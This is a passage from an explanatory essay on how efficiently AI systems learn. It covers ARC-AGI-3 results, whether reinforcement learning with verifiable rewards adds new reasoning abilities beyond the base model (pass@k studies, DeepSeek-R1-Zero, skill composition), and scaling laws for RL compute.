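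Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried the reverse experiment and gave a program some human-like knowledge from the start. They compared it with 300 people and with standard RL programs on 90 simple games, many with very sparse rewards. Their measure of efficiency was

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

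On this measure, DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, when such programs are still acting at random. In a game about catching butterflies, DDQN learned four levels within 20,000 steps but had not solved the fifth after a million, because the obstacles were arranged slightly differently.

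The program EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 games. It starts with built-in knowledge that the world contains objects that move, collide and pursue goals. It looks for the set of rules that best explains what it has seen, then brings together objects it has not yet seen collide to find out what happens. When the researchers replaced this directed exploration with random exploration, the program failed badly in many games.

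However, EMPA had a very favourable start. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it described rules in the same language that the researchers used to write the games. Games with ten kinds of object have more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules, but choosing one takes only about 125 bits of information. Biologists have no language that is guaranteed to contain the true rules of a cell. EMPA shows that the right starting knowledge can make learning a thousand times faster, but it doesn't show where a machine would get that knowledge in a messier field.

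### Unfamiliar games for trained models

Today's language models start with knowledge from pretraining and RL, so they can be compared with people as learners who have already had an education. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, makes this comparison. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed hope that ARC-AGI-3's scoring would allow the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency.

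*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of games in which a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and no one explains the controls or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. A game was accepted only if a program making random moves failed for a million steps on the levels after the first. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that, of the ten members of the public who tried each game, at least two finished every level.

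The score depends on how many actions a player needs. As *VISTA* (2026) sets out, the official scorer gives each completed level

min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A cap stops very efficient play on a few levels from making up for levels the AI never finished, and the final score is the average over all the games.

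Squaring heavily penalizes slow learning. An AI that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and an AI that needs ten times as many actions scores 1%. An AI that matches people on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. The human baseline excludes people who failed, so an ordinary participant would probably score well below 100%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking does not lower the score, because only actions in the game count. The score therefore measures how much experience a model needs in a new game, but not the computation it uses there or what it learned beforehand.

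Before the launch, the foundation held a competition with three hidden games. The winner, a small network that used RL to predict which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58%. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had reached. Both searched for a winning combination partly by chance, an approach that the scoring penalizes heavily.

### The 62.7% and the 99.9%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra on its Standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 99.9%.

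The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes for itself. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and software compresses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these features mattered for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

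Memory made more difference to Astra than extra reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had made, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

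The Standard result is the right one for comparing models from different companies or measuring progress since March, but the Provider Adapter result seems more relevant for judging whether a trained model adapts slowly. People remember their train of thought from one move to the next, and a model that doesn't is at a disadvantage that has little to do with learning. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even when it solved a game.

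This is strong evidence against the claim that trained models must adapt slowly, at least in small worlds with fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize warns that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. The result doesn't weaken the claim about training. A model may adapt quickly because developers have already given it far more experience than any person has had, possibly including many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle from an earlier version of the benchmark, used the correct colour for each number, although nobody had told it the colours. ARC Prize took this as a sign that the model had seen a lot of similar material in training.

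Astra's 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 per game, while the foundation paid human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Some later work, such as *VISTA*, uses the 25 public games. Scores on these are not comparable with Astra's, because the games are easier and developers can study them in advance.

### Sutskever's argument about generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, thinks the deeper cause of slow learning is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, November 2025). He thinks better value functions would only speed up what RL can already do.

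Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also choose RL tasks that look like the tests they want their models to do well on. This would explain why a model can excel at a difficult benchmark and then, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

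Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better way of learning than machines, and that their advantage is not just a large stock of inherited knowledge. He accepts part of the objection that the second student has had extra practice too, through childhood and evolution. Evolution may well have given people a great deal of built-in knowledge about seeing and moving, which would help explain how teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and our ancestors did neither.

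Dubey and colleagues' experiment can't settle this, because it tested knowledge about objects and space, where Sutskever grants that evolution helped. But his argument from mathematics also has a weakness. Students of mathematics have had years of language and schooling, and earlier generations developed the notation and lessons to suit human minds. People may learn mathematics quickly partly because of this preparation.

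Patel also replied that developers could train models on a wider range of tasks, including ones that call for good judgement. He suggested that pretraining might be like 10,000 hours of practice that the model already has before reinforcement learning starts. Sutskever agreed that pretraining covers a huge amount but doubted that it has a human equivalent. He said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

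Astra's results came about nine months later and count against Sutskever's claim if he means that models can't deal with anything unfamiliar. They count less against it if he means that models learn well only near what they have practised, since nobody has shown how far ARC-AGI-3 is from Astra's training. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) draws attention to a more testable prediction, that scaling models up 100 times would help but would not transform what they can do.

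The disagreement affects the cost of transformative AI. If people learn well because of some fairly simple principle, researchers might discover it and avoid most of the tries. Sutskever takes human learning as proof that this is possible. If people's advantage is mostly accumulated knowledge, developers will have to supply a substitute through pretraining or a great deal of practice. Sutskever also raises the possibility that neurons do more computation than researchers think, which could make human learning harder to match.

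Patel also distinguishes how many tries a learner needs from how easy it is to teach. A senior researcher can train a junior one by talking to them, showing them code and explaining how to think about a problem, without designing a reward for each skill. Current RL usually needs someone to build a task and a way to check the result. ARC-AGI-3 can't measure this difference, because every game has a definite winning state, so the player can tell when it has succeeded. A model could need very few tries in such games and still be hard to teach a kind of research for which no one can build a check.

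## What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

When a task's results can be checked automatically, for example against a known answer, developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The check provides the reward, so nobody has to judge the attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) call RLVR the key driver of models' recent advances in mathematics and programming. But they argue that it mainly helps models find solutions they could already produce, and that current versions don't teach new ways of reasoning. If that holds generally, reinforcement learning could make a model a more reliable scientist but could not supply scientific abilities that pretraining left out.

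### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that DeepSeek trained without supervised fine-tuning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*, describe the procedure. The company took a base model with 671 billion parameters and repeated these steps:

1. The model gets a question, with an instruction to write out its reasoning before its answer, and writes 16 responses.
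2. Software rewards each response for a correct answer and for following the requested format. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, and runs a program on a set of tests. Nothing scores the reasoning.
3. The group-comparison method from the programming example makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

This comparison gives a lot of weight to rare successes. A correct response gets an advantage of about +3.9 if it is the only correct one of the 16, but only about +0.26 if 15 are correct.

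Training took 10,400 updates, with 32 questions per update, and about 5.3 million responses. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%.

The responses also became much longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. The same team's longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became frequent after about 8,000 updates. This increase may be partly because the team doubled the maximum response length after 8,200 updates, when both response length and accuracy jumped.

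The RL stage used 512 processors for 198 hours, which would cost about $202,000 at rental prices. That is cheap for such a large improvement, but it excludes the cost of training the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

The improvement was also uneven. On a test of following instructions, the base model scored 58.6% and R1-Zero only 46.6%. On a broad test of knowledge, the score rose only slightly, from 87.1% to 88.8%. On a test of obscure facts, it rose from 20.1% to 30.3%. Practice at mathematics, programming, science and logic problems can't have taught the model many obscure facts, so RL probably made it better at using what it had already learned.

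### In what sense this was RL alone

R1-Zero is an example of RL on a base model. After pretraining, it had no worked human solutions to imitate, and it did without the kind of tree search that AlphaZero used. It still relied on people for its training questions, which were about 80,000 reasoning problems, many from examinations and competitions, each with a known answer or a set of tests.

Pretraining had also given the model plenty of examples of reasoning to build on. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. A sceptic could therefore say that R1-Zero's long chains of reasoning came indirectly from other AI systems.

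To test this, the team applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first of the new reasoning models. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. So RL can bring out better reasoning in a model that had no examples from reasoning models to copy. But the score was far below the larger model's 77.9%, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap is due to model size and how much to training data.

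The results depended heavily on the starting model. When the team tried RL on two other small models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully, and the models began to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. Qwen2-Math-7B is just as small but specialises in mathematics, which suggests that a base model's knowledge matters as well as its size.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

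A higher score on the first attempt can mean a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. To tell which, researchers let the model try each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of k attempts, and *pass@1* is the average success rate of a single attempt.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, the model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B.

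| Attempts per problem | Pass@k before RL | Pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model does far better on the first attempt, but the base model does better with 16 attempts because it can still solve B.

Researchers usually generate more attempts than k and calculate the average result for a random selection of k. If c of n attempts are right, the estimate for that problem is

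1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two right answers in ten attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

Pass@256 measures whether a model can reach a correct solution in 256 attempts, but it is a poor measure of how useful the model is, because someone with 256 answers still needs a way to find the right one.

### Base models that catch up

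Yue and colleagues compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models generally caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

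The group also trained a model itself, to see how the gap developed. It gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,000 competition-level mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem in each round, and tested it on 821 similar problems:

| Updates | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on the first attempt came early, while the range of problems the model could solve kept shrinking.

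One base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which were among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that the base model had missed. Lucky guesses could have inflated the base model's score in mathematics, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. Most of these problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The researchers could check only a few problems by hand, but guessing can't easily explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

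Reinforcement learning can lose rare solutions because the algorithm can reward a solution only when it appears, and in the meantime each update makes more common approaches more likely. A solution with a one-in-a-thousand chance appears in a group of 16 responses less than 2% of the time. Yue and colleagues made the trained model's choice of tokens more random, so that its responses were as varied as the base model's, but this closed only part of the gap between the two models.

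They found a different result for *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise reports that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME after distillation, but 47.0% when trained instead with more than 10,000 RL updates. So for a small model, imitating a stronger one may be much more effective than RL. But the stronger model had developed its reasoning through RL, so distillation may pass on abilities that RL helped to create.

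These results are good evidence about fairly small models after short training. Yue and colleagues' own run had 450 updates, whereas R1-Zero had 10,400. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do, and suggest that training with many rounds of feedback from an environment might.

### Longer training and worked examples

Liu and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result from longer training in *ProRL*. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model more than 2,000 updates on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, logic puzzles and science questions. To keep the model from settling too early on a few approaches, they penalised it for moving far from a reference version of itself, and periodically replaced that reference. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed to solve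 in every attempt.

The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, the trained model did no better with many attempts, or even did worse. This makes Liu and colleagues' results easier to reconcile with those of Yue and colleagues, who mostly tested mathematics and code. Pretraining text contains a lot of both, so a base model may already solve most of the problems occasionally, while it has more to learn about unusual logic puzzles. Liu and colleagues also started from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it could reason at length before the RL began.

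Like longer training, combining RL with imitation of a stronger model can extend what a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. For their curriculum, the researchers had each model attempt every problem up to 256 times, picked 20 that it could barely solve or just failed to solve, and trained it to imitate a stronger model's solutions to these. They then applied RL on suitably difficult problems, and ran the whole cycle three times. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models.

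The effect is large for so few worked examples. The examples gave the model a first success on problems where all its attempts had failed, and RL could then make that success more frequent. However, the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of choosing harder problems. The method also needs a stronger model or a person to supply the solutions, and neither can do so for an unsolved scientific problem.

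Even a clear gain in pass@256 doesn't prove that RL created an ability from nothing. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so the base model may very rarely solve a problem that looks impossible for it. RL needs some of these successes, or lessons from easier problems, to get started, as the theory of base-model coverage predicts.

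But making rare successes common can produce something new in practice. In the earlier example of a 200-step task, getting 99% of steps right instead of 90% raised the chance of success from almost zero to 13%. RL could produce this improvement just by selecting, at every step, among things the model could already do, and the model could then finish projects it would almost never have finished before. For automating research, whether a model can complete the work reliably matters more than whether the base model could already do each part.

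### Known skills in new combinations

It is hard to find out what a model learned from trillions of words, so some researchers teach a model a few separate skills and then test whether RL can teach it to combine them.

Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so they could not have appeared in the pretraining data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned each function separately. It was then trained with RL on problems that applied one function to the result of another. It learned to solve these problems and could also solve longer chains of functions than it had been trained on. RL on single functions didn't have this effect.

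*OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness with mathematical skills. Models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but usually failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy.

Models do much better if they practise combinations directly. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one was needed to solve the other. Practice on these pairs also helped with chains of three. Average accuracy on the longer chains was:

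| Model size (billion parameters) | RL on single problems | RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model that practices combining skills also gets better at each skill, but practicing the skills separately may not be enough for it to learn to combine them.

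Some kinds of combination are harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one answer is 3 × 7 + 5. After RL, models could solve games with more numbers than they had trained on and write expressions with structures they hadn't seen. They learned expressions that split the work evenly, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before those with one long chain of nested steps. They remained unreliable when the long chain was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

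Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills for the first time. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained a model on two kinds of algebra problem and then gave it RL on chains of three to five problems. RL substantially improved performance on these chains if the earlier supervised training had included some chains of two, but didn't help at all if it had included none, even though the model had both skills. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

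The length of the practice problems might explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues started RL with chains of two functions, which a model that knows both may sometimes solve by chance. The model in *Select and Improve* faced at least three problems in a row, and if it never got a whole chain right, RL had nothing to reinforce. If this is right, a model can learn long tasks by starting with short ones, provided each stage is only slightly harder than the last.

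Cotra hoped that skills would carry over from short tasks to long ones. In these experiments, they did so from short combinations to longer ones, but much less from isolated exercises. A model could therefore become excellent at statistics, programming and reading papers but still be poor at running a study that needs all three. Developers would have to give it small complete projects to practise on. They would also have to work out which skills to combine, which the researchers in these experiments already knew because they had designed the tasks.

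### Problems that models write themselves

R1-Zero didn't need solutions written by people, but it still needed their problems, which could run out or become too easy. Preparing these problems is already partly automated. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that an earlier DeepSeek model wrote test cases for some of the programming problems. DeepSeek discarded tests that rejected programs known to be correct and kept those that caught errors in faulty ones. People still wrote the problems and the programs used to check the tests.

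In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025), one model both writes problems and solves them. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then practises predicting the output, working out an input that would produce it, or reconstructing the program from examples. It gets no reward for writing a problem that it always or never solves, and otherwise gets more reward the harder the problem is. The trained models did about as well in mathematics and programming as similar models trained on thousands of human-written problems.

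This resembles AlphaZero's self-play, because the problems become harder as the solver improves. But AlphaZero started with random moves, while Absolute Zero started with a model already trained on a lot of code, so the "zero" in its name refers only to the data used for RL. The method works only where a computer can supply the right answer.

R-Zero, also from 2025, trains a model without such a check. One copy of the model writes mathematics problems, another answers each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Performance improved at first, but as the problems got harder, the most common answer was wrong more often, so the training increasingly rewarded mistakes.

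### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Ordinary text can also help with the shortage of problems. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason before predicting the next token of a document, and rewarded it if the prediction was right. Every token can then serve as a problem with a known answer, but the method takes a lot of compute because the model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning to predict one. Despite the title, they started from a model that had already finished pretraining and learned to reason.

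*RLP* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, proposes rewarding a piece of reasoning by how much it increases the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the real next token, compared with using no reasoning. Reasoning that raises the probability from 10% to 40% earns a positive reward even if the model would still have guessed another token. The model therefore gets useful feedback much more often than it would from a pass-or-fail reward, and it can start learning to reason before pretraining ends.

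These methods weaken Ord's objection that RL provides very little information, since they can give feedback throughout a text, not just at the end of a long task. But they reward a model for predicting what somebody wrote. That may teach it to reason well about existing knowledge, which would give later RL a better starting point. They do not reward the model for being right where the text is wrong, or for discovering something no one has written down.

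### More training for a large model

Most of the experiments on whether RL adds new abilities used models with fewer than 40 billion parameters. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives a recent result for one about a hundred times larger. Cognition, which makes coding agents, started from Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already had extensive RL for programming. Cognition then applied more RL of its own, with three times as many practice environments as it had used for its previous model, SWE-1.7. The reward was 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure, minus a penalty for the cost of the attempt. These are the company's own figures:

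| Benchmark | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% |

The extra RL added between 4.5 and 5.8 points on each benchmark, so the model could still improve through RL after its earlier RL training. An independent test would be more convincing, because Cognition has an interest in showing that its training works and FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark.

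Starting from a better model raised scores more than Cognition's RL did on three of the four benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4, Kimi K3 was 13.9 points ahead of SWE-1.7, and Cognition's RL added another 5.8. Kimi K3's lead came partly from its own earlier RL, so these results don't show that pretraining matters more than RL. SWE-2 scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, still far behind GPT-6 Astra's 57.9%.

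Cognition's comparison shows that a model can keep getting more reliable at long programming tasks after a great deal of RL, as long as developers can supply more environments and better checks. It doesn't settle whether RL taught the model anything new, because it doesn't show how often Kimi K3 would have solved the same tasks with hundreds of attempts. Cognition used earlier versions of SWE-2 to help make its checks harder to fool, so models are also taking over some of the work of preparing RL training from people.

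## How performance grows with the computation spent on RL

Cognition's figures compare a model before and after one round of extra RL. A developer can't tell from two points whether ten times more RL would add another five percentage points or nothing, so researchers have tried to find the whole curve of performance against computation. Its shape matters for Karnofsky's argument, because enough money will eventually buy almost any level of skill at a task if every tenfold increase in computation brings a similar gain. If the curve levels off, more money won't help unless the developer also changes something else.

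### Why RL lacked a scaling law

A *scaling law* is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and use to predict how a much larger run will turn out. Developers use them routinely in pretraining. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, uses a standard form:

L = E + a / C^b

L is the model's error in predicting text, and C is the computation spent on training. E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and a and b are numbers fitted to the small runs. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation removes about 11% of the remaining error above E.

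Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, list three things a developer wants to know before a big training run: how well the model will do, how to divide the computation between a larger model and more data, and which training settings to use. Earlier RL studies each answered only some of these questions and rarely checked their predictions on larger runs.

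Performance is harder to predict in RL than in pretraining for three reasons. An RL agent generates its own training data, which changes as the agent improves, while the text used in pretraining is fixed. A game's designers choose its rewards by judgement, so the score may not rise evenly with skill, whereas the prediction error measured in pretraining has a fixed meaning in information theory. And two RL runs with identical settings can perform very differently by chance.

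### Elo ratings for games with one player

Zheng and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, trained networks from scratch on two games. Starpilot is a space shooter, and Craftax is a survival game in which the player fights enemies and descends through a series of levels. Both games generate a new layout each time, so an agent can't memorise the right moves. The agents learned with A2C, a fairly simple policy-gradient method with a value function.

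The average score turned out to be a poor basis for prediction. Suppose a game gives one point for each enemy and 50 for reaching a new level. An agent may get steadily better at finding the way to that level while its average score hardly changes, until it jumps. A trend line will predict scores that are too low if it is fitted before the jump and too high if it is fitted across it.

Zheng and colleagues therefore adapted Elo, the rating system from chess. They had the final agent from every run play the same 1,024 versions of the game. They compared each pair of agents on each version, counting the higher score as a win and a tie as half a win, and calculated the ratings that best fit the results. An agent that plays at random has a rating of zero. Winning by one point counts the same as winning by a hundred, so uneven rewards distort the curve much less.

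The fitted laws, with C in FLOP, are

Starpilot: Elo = 241 × log₁₀ C − 3,186

Craftax: Elo = 224 × log₁₀ C − 1,987

Each tenfold increase in computation raises log₁₀ C by one, so it should add 224 points on Craftax. An agent rated d points above another should beat it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 224 points, the larger run should outscore the smaller one on about 78% of the versions of Craftax, counting ties as half. For Starpilot the figure is about 80%.

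The researchers fitted these laws to runs of between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP and then tested them on larger ones:

| Game | Training FLOP | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 |

At 100 times the computation of the largest run used for fitting, both agents fell about 80 points short of the prediction, an error of 11 percentage points in the win rate. That is a good prediction by the standards of RL. Similar lines fitted to the average score predicted much less accurately, and on Craftax the line didn't even match the runs it was fitted to.

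The Craftax result looks less impressive if we compare the last two rows. Between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the rating rose by only 98 points, less than half of what the law predicts. That gain corresponds to a win rate of 64%, while the predicted gain corresponds to 78%. The curve may be starting to flatten, but the shortfall may also be partly an artefact, because the researchers tried several model sizes at 10¹⁸ FLOP and only one at 10¹⁹.

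The largest run still set a record on Craftax, scoring 54.0% compared with the previous best published result of 20.6%. It used 135 billion frames of play, while the earlier record used 4 billion, so the result is evidence about the effect of more computation, not about learning from fewer tries. The run used about 1/7,000 of the computation that went into training OpenAI Five on Dota.

The study also gives a rare measurement of how experience should grow with model size. On Craftax, the best use of ten times more computation was a model about 2.7 times larger, trained on about 3.7 times more frames. At that rate, a model ten times larger needs roughly 21 times more experience, whereas Cotra's worked example assumed about six times more. If the Craftax pattern held for very large models, her formula would underestimate the computation needed to train them. The evidence for this is weak, because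 it comes from two games and some very small networks.

### Where the Craftax curve goes backwards

On Craftax, the best model size didn't grow steadily with the compute budget as it does in pretraining. A larger model did better than a smaller one with 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse with 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again with 10¹⁵.

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that a detail of the game is the cause. On most levels, the player has to defeat eight enemies to open the door to the next one. On the first level, the door is already open but hard to reach because stone surrounds it. In their account, the agents learned to fight first because fighting is easier. Then they learned to get to the door, which earns more reward, and stopped fighting even though fighting was still rewarded. Since they were replacing one skill with another, they didn't need a bigger network, and the smaller model had the advantage of training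 on more frames for the same computation. The records of what the agents achieved during training fit this explanation.

Researchers call it *ray interference* when one source of reward crowds out learning from another in this way. It depends on how a game arranges its rewards, so Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law applies to every environment. Elo is also limited because it only ranks agents against each other, so an agent with a high rating may still not be good enough for a job.

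### An S-shaped curve for language models

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large study of this kind on language models. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the processors used for AI training. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and regularly measured what share of attempts at these were right. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

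R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R is the success rate after C units of computation, and R₀ is the rate at the start.
- A is the *ceiling*, the rate that the curve approaches as computation grows without limit.
- C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues treat it as the measure of efficiency.

A run that uses ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the total possible gain if B is 1, and 99% if B is 2. Past that point, more computation on the same run adds almost nothing.

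Several choices raised the ceiling. The software that generated the model's answers and the software that trained it calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the update formula and putting more problems in each update also raised it. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final level. Using a larger model helped most clearly. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters at a time, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the RL computation.

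Other choices mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. One was to let the model keep generating answers while the training software updated it, which left fewer processors idle. Changing how the algorithm averages its updates or scales the advantages also had little effect on the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. The ceiling barely changed in most cases, so a bad choice may do less harm when the rest of the system is well designed.

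The ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one set of training problems, which the model went through repeatedly. It is not a general limit on what RL can teach. It depends heavily on engineering, since a fix to the arithmetic raised it by nine percentage points. But a developer who only adds computation will still be limited by it.

To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The results stayed close to the prediction. Such predictions help developers choose between recipes, because some that look better early on end up worse. But the test covered only a doubling of computation, while Zheng and colleagues tried to predict across a factor of 100. According to Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, a commentary on the study, leading developers were already predicting their learning curves, and others found this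 hard to copy.

A predicted curve also holds only if the run stays stable. Early in Microsoft AI's work, small numerical mismatches built up until some runs collapsed. Restarting from a version saved before the collapse often didn't work, because the parameters had already been damaged many updates earlier. The team instead took around a million pieces of reasoning that the model had written during RL, trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate them, and resumed RL from there. This method sustained gains over thousands of updates. The team describes the gains as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount. The middle of an S-curve looks the same, so this doesn't show that the gains will continue.

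### How to spend a fixed budget

A developer also has to decide what to do with the computation. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divide the total number of attempts, C, into three parts:

C = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

The experiments used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three language models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Before RL, one of the models succeeded in 30% to 60% of its attempts at mathematics problems in the easy set, and in at most about 6% of its attempts at those in the hard set.

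With a small budget, it was best to make a few attempts at each problem and update the model often. With a larger budget, it was better to make more attempts at each problem, up to a limit of about 512 on the easy set, where going as high as 2,048 didn't help. DeepSeek had used 16 attempts per problem for R1-Zero.

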